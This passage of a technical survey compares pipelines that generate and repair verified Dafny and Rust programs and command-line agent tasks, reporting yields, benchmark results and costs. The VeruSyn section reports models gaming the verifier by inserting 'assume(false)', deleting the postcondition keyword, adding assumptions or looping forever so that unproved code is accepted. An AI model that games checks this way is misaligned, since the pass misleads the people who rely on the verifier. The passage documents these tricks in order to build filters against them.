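| Soundness, output 5 | proved | proved |
| Contradiction, output not 5 | proved | not proved, weakness found |
| Perturbation, output 7 | not proved | proved, weakness found |
| Perturbation, output 4 | not proved | not proved, weakness missed |

The contradiction lemma is the stronger test, since it covers every wrong output. But the solver often cannot find the contradiction without hints, so a failed proof may not mean the lemma is false. Bakšys and colleagues added perturbation lemmas because checking one specific value is much easier.

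Perturbation lemmas also have weaknesses. Their results depend on which wrong answer is chosen, as the last row shows. A failed proof counts as evidence of a strong contract, so a weak contract looks strong if the solver cannot resolve a complicated postcondition. A sound contract could also be flagged by mistake if a problem has several correct answers and the model chooses one of them as its "wrong" output.

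The judge model receives the results and suggests changes, such as an additional postcondition. For the arithmetic progression, the revised contract requires the method to return true exactly when all neighbouring differences are equal. Proving this took more work, and the one-line calculation became a loop with two invariants. *SpecRL* (2026) applied a similar idea in training, rewarding a model for specifications that rule out deliberately wrong examples.

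The lemmas inform the judge's advice, so a weak contract can still get through. Bakšys and colleagues report no expert audit of the finished contracts, and the share that remain too weak is unknown. A comparable project gives a rough idea of how often such contracts need correcting. Breen and colleagues translated 250 contest problems into Dafny contracts, then corrected 14 (5.6 percent) that a model's review found did not match the original problem.

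### Success by difficulty

Most problems in TACO-verified have a difficulty grade. The table gives ATLAS's results for each grade, with average program lengths in characters. The last column estimates the relative effort behind each success as the total length of all programs, successful and failed, divided by the number of successes.

| Difficulty | Problems | Successes | Success rate | Length of successes | Length of failures | Characters per success |
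|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,456 | 2,572 | 47.1% | 3,848 | 6,531 | 11,200 |
| Medium | 1,353 | 338 | 25.0% | 4,902 | 6,879 | 25,600 |
| Medium hard | 1,801 | 451 | 25.0% | 5,226 | 6,929 | 26,000 |
| Hard | 1,256 | 260 | 20.7% | 5,692 | 7,270 | 33,500 |
| Very hard | 537 | 107 | 19.9% | 5,637 | 7,102 | 34,200 |
| Unknown | 2,000 | 689 | 34.5% | 4,559 | 6,929 | 17,700 |

The main divide is between easy problems and the rest. The success rate falls by almost half from easy to medium, but only by another five percentage points from medium to very hard. The two medium grades have the same rate, and the difference between hard and very hard is small enough to be due to chance.

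A success on a very hard problem took about three times as much program text as a success on an easy one. The true cost ratio is probably higher, because a failed problem uses its whole repair budget and the program lengths seem to count only one program per problem.

Failed programs are long at every difficulty grade, and the average one for an easy problem is longer than the average successful one for a very hard problem. Bakšys and colleagues conclude that failures are complicated but wrong programs, not trivial attempts. Repair may also lengthen failed programs, since a model that cannot complete a proof tends to add more hints. Either way, unusual length could be an early sign that an attempt will fail.

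The accepted programs are easier than the seeds. Easy problems make up 44 percent of the seeds and 58 percent of the accepted programs, while the two hardest grades fall from 14 percent to 8 percent.

Success also varied by problem type, at 14.1 percent for data structures, 13.1 percent for search, 6.1 percent for sorting and 4.4 percent for range queries. Range queries ask about stretches of a list, such as which k neighbouring numbers have the largest sum. Bakšys and colleagues suggest that proofs about groups of items are harder than proofs about single items, though they say this needs more study. The two lowest rates fit that explanation, because range queries concern groups of items and a sorting contract must describe the whole list.

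The successes in the table add up to 4,417, but the pipeline produced 2,751 finished programs, and the paper does not explain the difference. The table may count programs that verified, including some that later failed the tests or the contract check. An intermediate count would be consistent with the training data, which includes 5,225 examples of contract writing, since 4,417 lies between that number and 2,751. If the missing 1,666 programs were spread evenly across the grades, the success rate would be about 29 percent for easy problems and 12 percent for very hard ones. The rates by problem type are all lower than the table's rate for very hard problems, so they probably count finished programs or something similar.

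The safer figure for the whole pipeline is a yield of 21 to 22 percent, or 2,751 programs from about 12,800 problems. *Toward Automated Contamination free Dafny Benchmark Generation* (2026) describes a similar pipeline that produced 76 Dafny programs from the first 200 LeetCode problems, or 38 percent, but its checks may differ from ATLAS's.

Newer models still do much worse on hard problems. Breen and colleagues built their agent on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave it contest problems with ready-made contracts, and allowed up to 20 attempts per problem.

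| Difficulty | GPT-5.5, one attempt | AxDafny, up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13% | 75% |
| Medium | 14% | 52% |
| Hard | 4% | 28% |

Easy and medium problems have about the same success rate on the first attempt and differ only after repair, so a pipeline that estimated difficulty from first-pass rates alone would miss the difference.

Many of the programs that AxDafny verified ran out of time or memory on the original contest tests. Of the 75 it verified on easy problems, 32 passed the tests, and of the 52 on medium problems, 6 passed. None of the others gave a wrong answer. They failed partly because Dafny's translation into Python is slow, and partly because the contracts specify what a program returns but not how long it may take. ATLAS's contracts don't limit running time either, and a model trained on slow programs may learn to write them.

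The number of contest problems also limits how far ATLAS can grow. *Formal Disco* (Poesia, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by having models invent programs from the descriptions of random software projects. Other models then repair the programs that fail and extend those that verify. The method has produced more than 100,000 programs in three verification languages. But an invented program has no outside solution or tests to show that its contract captures what anyone wanted. ATLAS's lemmas could not check this, because they depend on knowing the right answers in advance.

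### From 2,751 programs to 19,385 training examples

Bakšys and colleagues kept the pipeline's intermediate work, including failed attempts and the judge's feedback, and divided it into six tasks.

| Task for the model in training | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Write a contract from the problem description | 5,225 | 27.0% |
| Repair an implementation | 4,562 | 23.5% |
| Write the whole program from the description | 2,751 | 14.2% |
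| Write the program from the contract | 2,751 | 14.2% |
| Repair a contract | 2,353 | 12.1% |
| Restore missing proof hints | 1,743 | 9.0% |

The two repair tasks supply 6,915 examples, or 36 percent of the total. For the hint task, Bakšys and colleagues removed the hints from finished programs and kept the programs that no longer verified. About 1,000 still verified, so the solver can prove more than a third of the dataset's programs without hints.

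The total comes to just over seven examples per finished program, but many examples do not depend on a finished program. There are nearly twice as many contract-writing examples as finished programs, so many of the contracts probably belong to problems that ATLAS never solved. Those contracts passed the compiler and the judge, but no program has been proved to meet them, so the training data could include contracts that no program can satisfy.

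### Results after fine-tuning

Bakšys and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, a small open model, and tested it on two benchmarks. DafnyBench contains 782 programs with their hints removed, and the model has to restore enough hints for each program to verify. In DafnySynthesis, the model writes a whole program, including its contract, from a short description, a method signature and three tests. The table shows the share of tasks solved in one attempt and within the maximum allowed, which was ten attempts on DafnyBench and five on DafnySynthesis.

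| Model | DafnyBench, 1 attempt | DafnyBench, 10 attempts | DafnySynthesis, 1 attempt | DafnySynthesis, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 31.8% | 32.4% | 7.5% | 15.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 55.8% | 56.9% | 39.0% | 65.8% |
| Without the lemma checks | 52.2% | 56.4% | 36.4% | 58.4% |
| Without test cases | 54.9% | 56.5% | 32.6% | 59.6% |

The gain on DafnyBench is larger than it looks, because 26.9 percent of its programs verify with no hints. On the rest, the model's success rate rose from about 8 percent to 41 percent.

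Extra attempts hardly helped the fine-tuned model on DafnyBench, even though more than a third of its training examples were repairs. Claude 3 Opus went from 53.8 to 67.8 percent over ten attempts. Bakšys and colleagues blame the plateau on the fine-tuned model's small size, suggesting that it may lack the capacity to use the verifier's feedback. Banerjee and colleagues got 68 percent from a model of the same size, but they trained it on larger models' attempts at benchmark programs and gave it extra tools during the test.

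The DafnySynthesis result is harder to interpret because the model writes its own contract. The benchmark counts a program as correct if it verifies and its contract is not trivial, so a program with a weak contract can pass. The share of programs that do what the description asked is therefore at most 65.8 percent.

Removing the lemma checks or the tests made almost no difference on DafnyBench, where the contracts are already fixed. On DafnySynthesis, removing them lowered the score after five attempts by 7.4 and 6.2 points, respectively. This suggests that the checks help a model that must write contracts, but the evidence is not strong, because the differences amount to 13 and 11 of the 178 test tasks and the paper reports no repeated runs. However, the scoring does little to penalise weak contracts, so it could understate the benefit of checks that make contracts stronger.

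Larger models were already ahead on DafnyBench without this training. Bursuc and colleagues measured 89.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 75.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.0 percent for GPT-5. By June 2026, Breen and colleagues reached 92.7 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. ATLAS's data made a small model much better at Dafny, but the experiment does not show whether it would improve a frontier model.

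### The missing cost

The ATLAS paper does not report the cost of generating the data. It also does not give the model that wrote the programs or the number of repair rounds allowed, so the cost cannot be reconstructed from token prices. About 12,800 seed problems yielded 2,751 programs, or one program for about every 4.65 problems. If ATLAS spent 20 cents on each problem, a finished program cost about 93 cents, and if it spent $5, a program cost about $23.

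Without the actual cost, ATLAS cannot show whether its verified programs are cheaper than those a Dafny expert would write, whether the lemma checks justify their extra model calls and solver time, or whether repairing hard problems was a better use of money than finding more easy ones.

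## VeruSyn: verified Rust programs and the use of failed proofs

VeruSyn, the pipeline in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, produced 6.9 million verified Rust programs, about 2,500 times as many as ATLAS. Its developers also calculated the cost of the proofs their trained model wrote, which lets us ask whether the data made proofs cheaper.

### Verus and the shortage of verified Rust

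Verus checks programs written in Rust, which developers increasingly choose over C for operating systems and storage software. It works much like Dafny and uses the same Z3 solver. Its users call the hints proof annotations. *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of binary search, where one annotation is the loop invariant that the target always lies within the part of the list not yet ruled out.

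The eight open-source systems mentioned earlier provide fewer than 1,000 separate proof tasks. VeruSyn's developers doubt that all verified Verus code will total more than a million lines in the next couple of years, and they consider that amount too small to train a model.

### Two earlier datasets

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) addressed the shortage by translating Dafny programs into Verus. A Llama model generated 256 translations of each program. If none verified, it repaired the most promising ones, ranked by how many functions already verified and how many errors remained. This turned 562 Dafny programs into 247 Verus programs. Filters against cheating were essential. Without them, the model began using the statement "assume(false)", which makes any program verify, and the trick soon spread to all its output because accepted programs served as examples for the next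 round.

Chen and colleagues built a larger dataset, SAFE, from 45,395 small functions. GPT-4o rewrote them in the part of Rust that Verus supports, and 21,398 compiled. Models then added specifications. The pipeline kept a specification if it accepted at least 80 percent of the known correct outputs and rejected at least 60 percent of altered ones. GPT-4o proved only a little over 1,000 functions in a month of non-stop calls, but that was enough to start fine-tuning an open model. After three rounds, SAFE had 9,706 verified programs.

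Whenever a proof eventually passed, Chen and colleagues also paired it with each earlier failed version and Verus's error report, which gave 10,486 examples of repair. They then compared repair with fresh attempts, using the same number of samples for each. On 1,435 test functions, the trained model proved 44.7 percent with two fresh attempts and 48.4 percent with one attempt and one repair. On 139 functions with human-written specifications, the figures were 46.8 and 49.6 percent. Further repair rounds added less than a percentage point, so returns diminished quickly here too.

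The supply of source programs limited the size of both the SAFE and AlphaVerus datasets, and those programs were unlike real systems. Loop invariants appear in 46 percent of SAFE's programs and 79 percent of AlphaVerus's, but in under 10 percent of proof tasks from real systems.

### Generating programs from nothing and from a tutorial

VeruSyn starts with Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned on SAFE, and has it write both the programs and the proofs. In the first method, free generation, the developers give the model the usual instructions for proving a program but leave out the program. The model then writes its own program with a specification, followed by a version with proof annotations. Free generation stops when 95 percent of the latest 500 programs duplicate earlier ones.

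The second method starts from the official Verus tutorial. Verus experts wrote nearly 1,000 seed programs, each showing one feature of the language, and the model wrote 2,000 new programs from each seed and the matching tutorial text. The developers then measured which features were still rare, asked the experts for more seeds on those, and had the model write 4,000 programs per seed.

VeruSyn removes duplicates, runs Verus on the remaining programs, and tries once to repair each failure. Programs that pass the first check become direct examples, and successful repairs become repair examples. The developers fine-tuned a new model on the first round's output and repeated the process. The table gives counts in millions, with percentages calculated from the rounded counts.

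| | Round 1, free | Round 1, tutorial | Round 2, free | Round 2, tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 6.4 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 5.8 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 4.2 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Passed at first | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Passed after repair | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| First-pass rate | 21% | 13% | 71% | 27% |
| Share of failures repaired | 3% | 7% | 44% | 21% |

The first-pass rate for free generation rose from 21 to 71 percent, but part of the rise may come from easier programs, because the model chose its own problems. In the second round, 78 percent of its programs were duplicates, and only about 16 percent of free drafts gave a new program that passed at once, while 44 percent of repairs succeeded. Repair was therefore the better use of a model call in that round, unless a repair cost nearly three times as much as a draft. In the first round, free drafts had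 done far better than repairs, at 14 percent against 3.

Tutorial seeds were needed because free generation keeps producing the same kinds of programs. A model trained on SAFE mostly writes small programs with loops, Verus keeps the ones it can prove, and the next model trains on those. A seed sets the topic independently of what the model tends to write. VeruSyn lists 20 Verus features and counts how many appear in at least 0.5 percent of programs. The count is 4 for SAFE, 5 for AlphaVerus, 12 for VeruSyn's generated programs and 16 for the real systems. All 20 appear somewhere in VeruSyn, the rarest in 8,611 programs.

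The seeds helped less with real proofs than one would expect from the coverage figures. The developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the model they used for all their main tests, separately on about a million programs of each kind. With 100 attempts per task, it proved 11 percent of real-system tasks after training on free programs and 13 percent after training on tutorial programs. On short textbook-style programs, it proved 71 percent after training on free programs and 59 percent after training on tutorial programs.

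VeruSyn's models also found ways to make Verus accept programs without proving their specifications. One deleted the keyword that introduces the postconditions, which turned them into preconditions and left nothing to prove. Others added assumptions, or put an endless loop before the return statement, because the Verus version of the time treated everything after such a loop as proved. The pipeline therefore compares each function's specification before and after the proof and rejects new assumptions. In 2025, Verus began requiring proof that loops end. This broke existing programs, and about 0.8 million of the 7.7 million could not be updated. The final set has 5.7 million direct examples and 1.2 million repair examples. The paper describes no counterpart to SAFE's filter for weak specifications, so an unknown share of the 6.9 million examples may prove very little.

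### Long reasoning from an agent

The generated programs are short, whereas a proof task from a real system averages 954 lines, including the definitions it depends on. To teach longer reasoning, the developers recorded GitHub's Copilot coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, as it wrote proofs. They gave the agent one try at each of 2,000 generated programs with the proofs removed, and it proved 871. They also gave it three tries at each of 289 tasks from three real systems, and 524 of the 867 tries succeeded.

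VeruSyn turned each successful run into one long example, from the unproved program to the finished proof. It also split the runs at each call to Verus, so that each segment contains a failed proof, the agent's reasoning about the errors and its next attempt, even if that attempt also failed. This produced 3,162 repair examples, which brought the total to 4,557 with the 1,395 full runs.

These few thousand examples accounted for most of the model's success on tasks from real systems. The model solved 15 percent of tasks when trained on all 6.9 million generated programs without agent runs, and 35 percent when trained on the agent runs alone. It solved 35 to 40 percent when trained on the agent runs and 0.5 percent of the generated programs, about 35,000, and adding more programs made little difference. The quality of the agent also mattered, as the result fell from 39 to 15 percent when the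 runs came from the cheaper o4-mini instead of Sonnet 4.5.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) reused the VeruSyn data in *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation*, hoping that training on failed proofs would teach a model to respond to compiler and test errors. Their model translated 87.2 percent of test programs, but it also trained on ordinary Rust code and paired C and Rust programs, so that figure does not isolate the effect of the failed proofs.

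### Results on real systems

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains the 849 proof tasks from the eight systems, with the human proofs removed but the statements of any helper lemmas kept. VeruSyn's developers had trained on 289 of the tasks, so they tested on the other 560. The table shows the share proved within a given number of samples. In the last column, if all 100 samples fail, the model repairs the ten most promising, ten times each, for five rounds.

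| Model | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 100, then up to 500 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, untrained on Verus | 1% | 3% | 4% | 10% | 19% |
| Same, trained on SAFE | 1% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| Same, trained on AlphaVerus | 1% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 15% |
| Same, trained on VeruSyn | 7% | 20% | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 1% | 4% | 6% | 15% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 26% | 36% | 39% | 46% | 54% |

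Training on SAFE raised the model's score on short programs from 3 to 65 percent with 100 attempts, but made it worse at real systems than no Verus training. Training on VeruSyn's agent runs instead hurt the model on short programs, where the share it proved in a single attempt fell from 57 to 18 percent, though most of the loss disappeared with 100 attempts.

### Whether proofs became cheaper

With 100 samples, the VeruSyn model cost 17 cents per task and Sonnet 4.5 cost $8.04, a 47-fold difference. With repairs, the costs were 61 cents and $39.24.

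This overstates the saving, because the smaller model needs 100 samples to prove 39 percent of tasks and Sonnet 4.5 needs 10. If each model's samples all cost the same, the smaller model costs 17 cents and Sonnet 4.5 costs 80, so the smaller model is about a fifth of the price. The comparison also includes 47 tasks too long for the smaller model to read, which the paper scores as failures, apparently for every model. The paper's averages are consistent only if Sonnet 4.5's cost includes those tasks and the smaller model's does not.

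Asking Sonnet 4.5 for 100 independent answers is also wasteful. Yang and colleagues ran commercial models as agents that can run Verus, read the errors and search its standard library. They tried a general coding agent and one of their own that plans each step and uses specialised prompts. On all 849 tasks, the coding agent's success rate ranged from 17 percent with o4-mini, at 81 cents per task, to 94 percent with Claude Opus 4.5, at $13.65 per task. Weighting their results for each system gives figures for VeruSyn's 560 tasks.

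| Model | Method | Tasks proved | Cost per task | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeruSyn model | Samples and repairs | 49% | $0.61 | about $1.20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Samples and repairs | 54% | $39.24 | $73 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Planning agent | 56% | $0.50 | $0.90 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Planning agent | 69% | $1.42 | $2.00 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Coding agent | 83% | $5.35 | $6.40 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Coding agent | 94% | $11.50 | $12.20 |

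GPT-5 with the planning agent proved more tasks than the VeruSyn model for less money, without special training. The claim in the paper's title is therefore true in comparison with the same commercial models sampled without an agent, but not with a well-run agent. The title also attributes the result to scale, although the generated programs mattered much less than the agent runs. An agent might improve the VeruSyn model too, but the model's developers left that to future work.

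The 61-cent figure may be too low because it is based on Hugging Face's price for the standard Qwen model, and a buyer would have to host the trained version. The developers report about 50 hours of evaluation on 32 H200 chips, or 1,600 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $3,200, about ten times the cost of running the benchmark with repairs at the list price. Other tests account for some of that time, but probably not most of it.

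All these prices also apply only when people have already written the specifications and split the hard proofs into lemmas. On the 460 tasks whose human proofs used lemmas, removing the lemmas lowered Opus 4.5's success rate only from 92 to 87 percent but raised the cost to $52 per task. In the hardest system, a controller for managing server clusters, Opus 4.5 proved 41 percent of the tasks at $96 each.

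### The one-time cost of the data

The VeruSyn paper does not report what the dataset cost, but the cost of drafting can be estimated. If each of the 43.2 million drafts took 1,000 tokens at the smaller Qwen model's listed price of 20 cents per million tokens, drafting would cost about $8,600, or an eighth of a cent per accepted program. A 70-billion-parameter model would cost more, and repairs would add to the total.

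The agent runs would have cost roughly $1.50 per example, more than 1,000 times the price of a generated program. This estimate puts the 867 runs at about $5,100, based on the costs that Yang and colleagues report for the same agent on the same three systems. It also assumes a dollar each for the 2,000 runs on shorter programs, or about $2,000. Training the final model took another 1,600 GPU-hours, or $3,200 at the same assumed hourly rate.

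Agent runs and training therefore cost about $10,000 before any later proofs. Trying the VeruSyn model first and giving its failures to Sonnet 4.5's coding agent could recover that money. This would cost at least $3.35 per task instead of $5.35, a saving of at most $2, so recovering the $10,000 would take at least about 5,000 tasks. The eight systems together supplied only 849 tasks.

The experts' time is additional. If each of the first 1,000 tutorial seeds took half an hour to write, people who know Verus well would have spent about 500 hours on them.

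## SkillSynth and FACET: command-line tasks built and repaired by agents

The few thousand agent runs in VeruSyn's data helped more with real proofs than its millions of generated programs. Recording such runs requires tasks, and good ones are scarce for agents that work on the command line, where they type commands and read the output. Version 2.0 of *Terminal-Bench* (2026), a widely used benchmark for these agents, has only 89 tasks, each with a solution written by a person. SkillSynth and FACET use generate-check-repair loops to produce thousands of tasks. Each candidate is a whole task, so a repair may have to change the problem statement, the tests or the computer's starting files.

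### The four parts of a task

A command-line task consists of an instruction, a starting environment, a reference solution and tests. The instruction tells an agent what to do. The environment is a container, an isolated system with its own files, programs and services. The reference solution is a script that completes the task, and the agent never sees it. After the agent finishes, the tests check the container and pass or fail the result.

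Suppose the instruction asks the agent to count the failed logins per user in a server log and save the counts as a table. The log's name in the container may differ from its name in the instruction, or the reference solution may need a program that the container lacks. Or the tests may require the users in alphabetical order, even though the instruction doesn't mention it. If the reference solution happens to sort the names, it passes, while an agent that follows the instruction but leaves the names unsorted fails.

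*FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a task when the environment builds, the tests fail on the untouched environment, the reference solution runs from a clean start, and the tests then pass. Requiring the tests to fail at first excludes tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

None of the four conditions involves the instruction. The login task with the unstated sorting rule would meet all of them, because the log exists, the table is missing at the start, and the reference solution creates it in the right order. FACET therefore relies on how it writes the instruction to keep it consistent with the tests, whereas SkillSynth adds a separate check.

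### SkillSynth: tasks from chains of skills

In *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs*, Fan, Yu and colleagues start from skills, which are written procedures for agents that people share on GitHub and in public registries. SkillSynth describes each skill by the state of the computer before and after it. For example, a skill might start from a Python project with failing tests, run the tests and save the output. SkillSynth links two skills when the end state of one matches the starting state of the other. The resulting graph has 82,073 states and more than 16 million possible chains of seven or more skills.

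SkillSynth samples chains from this graph, and a team of agents turns each chain into the four parts of a task. The sampling favours states it has used less often, because a few generic states connect to hundreds of others and would otherwise appear in most tasks.

The order of the skills matters. When the developers gave the same agents random combinations of two to seven skills, they tended to write tasks with many small requirements but few steps. Hy3 Preview, a Tencent model, failed all three attempts on 27 percent of those tasks, compared with 38 percent of tasks built from chains and 16 percent of tasks built on a single skill.

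The loop checks each finished draft by running the reference solution in the container and then the tests, and by having a language model judge whether the instruction and the tests match. A draft that fails goes back to the agents for at most three repair cycles.

Of 3,721 attempts, 3,560 (95.7 percent) passed execution and about 3,420 (92.0 percent) passed both checks. Repair recovered 721 tasks. If those 721 are among the tasks that passed both checks, about 2,700 (73 percent) passed both without repair. If they are instead the tasks that repair got through execution, 76 percent passed execution without repair.

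On the same figures, repair fixed between 71 and 82 percent of the drafts that failed at first. If each of the three cycles fixed the same share of the remaining failures, that share was 34 to 44 percent, well below the first-pass rate. By the condition derived earlier, a repair cycle is then better value than a draft from a new chain only if it costs less than about half as much. New chains are plentiful, so the main reason to repair drafts is to keep the harder chains in the dataset.

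Some drafts still failed to run after repair, mainly because the snapshot, the saved copy of the container's files, was corrupted. The errors arose in the first round of writing, and several repair cycles did not remove them. A chain probably makes this worse, because each step uses the files left by the previous one, and editing a later script does not restore damaged files. SkillSynth recommends rerunning such a chain from the beginning with more randomness in the model's output. This makes sense if the fault is in the draft rather than the chain, since about three quarters of drafts pass.

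About 137 tasks ran correctly but failed the model's judgement, which accounts for the gap between 95.7 and 92.0 percent. In 77 percent of the judged failures, the tests required too much, as in the sorting example, or too little. The execution check cannot detect either fault because the reference solution still passes.

These faults do the most harm in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior passes the tests. The developers therefore left the 137 tasks out of reinforcement learning but kept them for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned on failed runs as well as successful ones, so a wrong test result mattered less there.

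### What $27.3 buys

SkillSynth's tasks cost $27.3 per verified task, or about $93,000 for all that passed both checks. The cost per task is about a thousand times SWE-smith's cost per planted bug, but SWE-smith reuses existing projects, while SkillSynth's agents have to create the files, the solution and the tests.

So few attempts failed that counting them would change the cost per task only slightly. If the price covered only successful attempts, and each failure cost three times as much as a success because it used every repair cycle, the full cost would be about $34 per task.

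A price per verified task probably leaves out the cost of solving the tasks, which happens after verification. The developers had MiniMax M2.7, a cheap model, attempt each of the 3,560 tasks three times, which gave 10,680 runs for fine-tuning. Building the graph also cost money, but that cost can be spread over later tasks.

### FACET: the environment comes first

Shi and colleagues also start from public skills, keeping 71,341 after filtering. Each seed combines a realistic situation with several skills that the situation requires. Models expand the seed into a detailed description and then into outlines of the solution and the instruction.

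FACET then builds the container before it writes anything else, so the models that write the other parts can look at the actual files in the running container. Models working only from a description could make different assumptions about file names, data formats and software versions. If a repair renames a file, the later parts use the new name.

When the container fails to build, an agent gets the error messages and the task description, and tries up to three repairs. The description is included so that the agent does not drop a requirement just to make the build succeed.

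Next, a model writes the instruction, then the reference solution. FACET runs the solution, and a model writes the tests using the container's state before and after the run. If the finished task fails the acceptance rule, a separate step uses the record of the run to identify the faulty part, and FACET changes only that part. It repairs the environment after a build failure, the solution after a crash, and the tests if a check is badly written. FACET allows up to five rounds and repeats the whole validation in a clean container after each.

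This saves the cost of rewriting parts that already work. As in InterWebCoder, though, a wrong diagnosis could loosen a sound test.

### Solution before tests, or tests before solution

Shi and colleagues built tasks from the same 100 seeds in three ways to test how much the writing order matters. A task counts as valid if it passes the full validation.

| Order of writing | Reached validation | Valid before repair | Repaired | Repair rounds allowed | Final yield |
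|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, solution, tests (FACET) | 99 | 46 | 37 of 53 | 5 | 83 |
| Instruction, tests, solution | 91 | 22 | 41 of 69 | 3 | 63 |
| All three in one call | 96 | 36 | 29 of 60 | 3 | 65 |

The final yields are not directly comparable because FACET's order had five repair rounds and the others had three. If each round fixed the same share of the remaining failures, three rounds would have repaired about 27 of FACET's 53 failures, for a yield of roughly 73. Early rounds usually fix more than later ones, so the yield after three rounds would probably be somewhat higher, and FACET's order would still lead.

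The results before repair do not have this problem. Tests written before the solution often disagreed with it, and these mismatches caused 56.5 percent of the failures in the tests-first order. Among the 88 seeds that reached validation in all three versions, only FACET's order succeeded on 29 and only the tests-first order succeeded on 9, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence against writing everything in one call is weaker. On 27 seeds only FACET's order succeeded, and on 18 only the single call did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The single call was also faster, taking 2.8 minutes per task compared with 4.1 for FACET's three calls. Dividing by the share of tasks valid before repair gives about 7.5 minutes per valid task for the single call and 8.9 for FACET's order. These times leave out validation and repair, and the single call needs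 repair more often.

Tests written last may fit incidental details of one solution, such as the sorted names in the login example, and the yield does not measure this problem. Shi and colleagues reduce the risk by testing the final state instead of the exact commands and by ignoring details such as timestamps.

FACET also looked for the opposite fault, tests that are too lax, by running incomplete solutions against them. It checked 95 of the tasks written in a single call, and the incomplete solution passed in nine. It checked only seven of the tasks written in FACET's own order, so how often their tests are too lax is unknown.

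### From 7,852 seeds to 6,078 tasks

The full run shows where FACET loses candidates and how many it gets back.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Seeds | 7,852 |
| Environment works at the first build | 6,630 |
| Environment works after repair | 874 more |
| Enter task validation | 7,446 |
| Valid before repair | 2,856 |
| Valid after repair | 3,222 more |
| Accepted | 6,078 |

Once the environments worked, and before validation, Shi and colleagues removed 58 tasks for faults such as weak tests, ambiguous outputs and shortcuts that would let an agent skip the work. The overall yield was 77 percent, and repair more than doubled the number of accepted tasks.

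In FACET, 38 percent of tasks passed validation on the first attempt, about half of SkillSynth's rate. FACET's tasks average 23 tests each, which leaves more room for inconsistencies between the instruction, solution and tests. Repair recovered 70 percent of the failures in up to five rounds, or about 21 percent per round if the rate were constant. That is again lower than the first-pass rate, so repair is cheaper than starting over only if a round costs less than roughly 56 percent of writing all three parts anew. A repair that rewrites one of them may well meet that condition.

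In another test, Shi and colleagues gave 500 seeds to FACET, to a simplified FACET that skipped the expansion of the scenario, and to their reconstruction of the published method TerminalWorld. FACET delivered the fewest complete packages, 395 compared with 437 and 449, but 350 of them passed validation, compared with 78 and 139. FACET had 182 packages that passed without repair, which is still more than the total that passed from either of the other pipelines. The reconstruction may perform worse than the original TerminalWorld, because a coding agent adapted it to seeds it was not designed for.

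Shi and colleagues give no cost in dollars, so FACET's price per task cannot be set beside SkillSynth's.

### Recursive Synthesis: five cents a task

*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi et al., 2026) reports a cost of about 5 cents per accepted task, less than 1/500 of SkillSynth's. Its loop makes existing tasks harder instead of creating new ones from scratch. It started from 639 working tasks based on recordings of real command-line sessions. For each task, a model extends the reference solution, adjusts the environment, updates the tests and then rewrites the instruction. The loop checks the new task in a fresh container and allows at most two repair attempts. Accepted tasks become seeds for the next round, and fifteen rounds produced 37,484 tasks.

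One task initially required the agent to compare pairs of data files and save six reports, and the solution was 10 lines long. By the fifth round, the agent had to find and fix errors in the file that lists the comparisons before running them. By the fifteenth, it also had to repair the data, reconcile the expected counts and write a diagnosis, and the solution had grown to 347 lines.

The price of 5 cents per task is low partly because each rewrite starts from a task that works and partly because of the model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each rewrite takes at least six model calls, and only about 530 of every 1,000 attempts end in an accepted task, so an accepted task needs at least 11 calls, at less than half a cent each. The 5 cents therefore probably excludes the cost of running the containers.

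The 5-cent figure is also an average over all rounds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that tasks from later rounds cost more, but they don't give prices by round. The median solution grew from 67 lines in the first round to 374 in the last, and the median number of tests grew from 17 to 57. The model has to read and write all of this. The yield per attempt hardly changed, so the increase in cost comes from longer tasks rather than more failures.

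*T1* (2026), a later project that trained an agent by reinforcement learning, audited the accepted tasks and kept only 15,000. If the rest are unusable, the cost rises to about 12 or 13 cents per usable task, excluding the audit.

### Hard or broken

All three pipelines produce tasks that current models often fail.

| Tasks | Solver | Attempts per task | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSynth | Hy3 Preview | 3 | 62% |
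| FACET, sample of 100 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 35% |
| Recursive Synthesis, round 1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 | 90% |
| Recursive Synthesis, round 15 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 | 2.5% |

If no model solves a task, the task may be hard, which makes it valuable, or it may be broken and worthless. The reference solution proves that the tests can pass, but not that an agent could know what the tests require.

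With one attempt per task on FACET's full set, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.9 percent of the tasks it completed but passed 89.4 percent of the individual tests. More than half of its failed runs missed only one or two tests. Shi and colleagues found that such runs often did the main work but got a small detail wrong, such as the value of a field. These near misses are likely when a task has many tests. If an agent had an independent 89.4 percent chance of passing each of 23 tests, it would pass all of them only 8 percent of the time. But an agent could also miss one test because that test is unfair, and pass counts alone cannot show whether the agent or the test was at fault.

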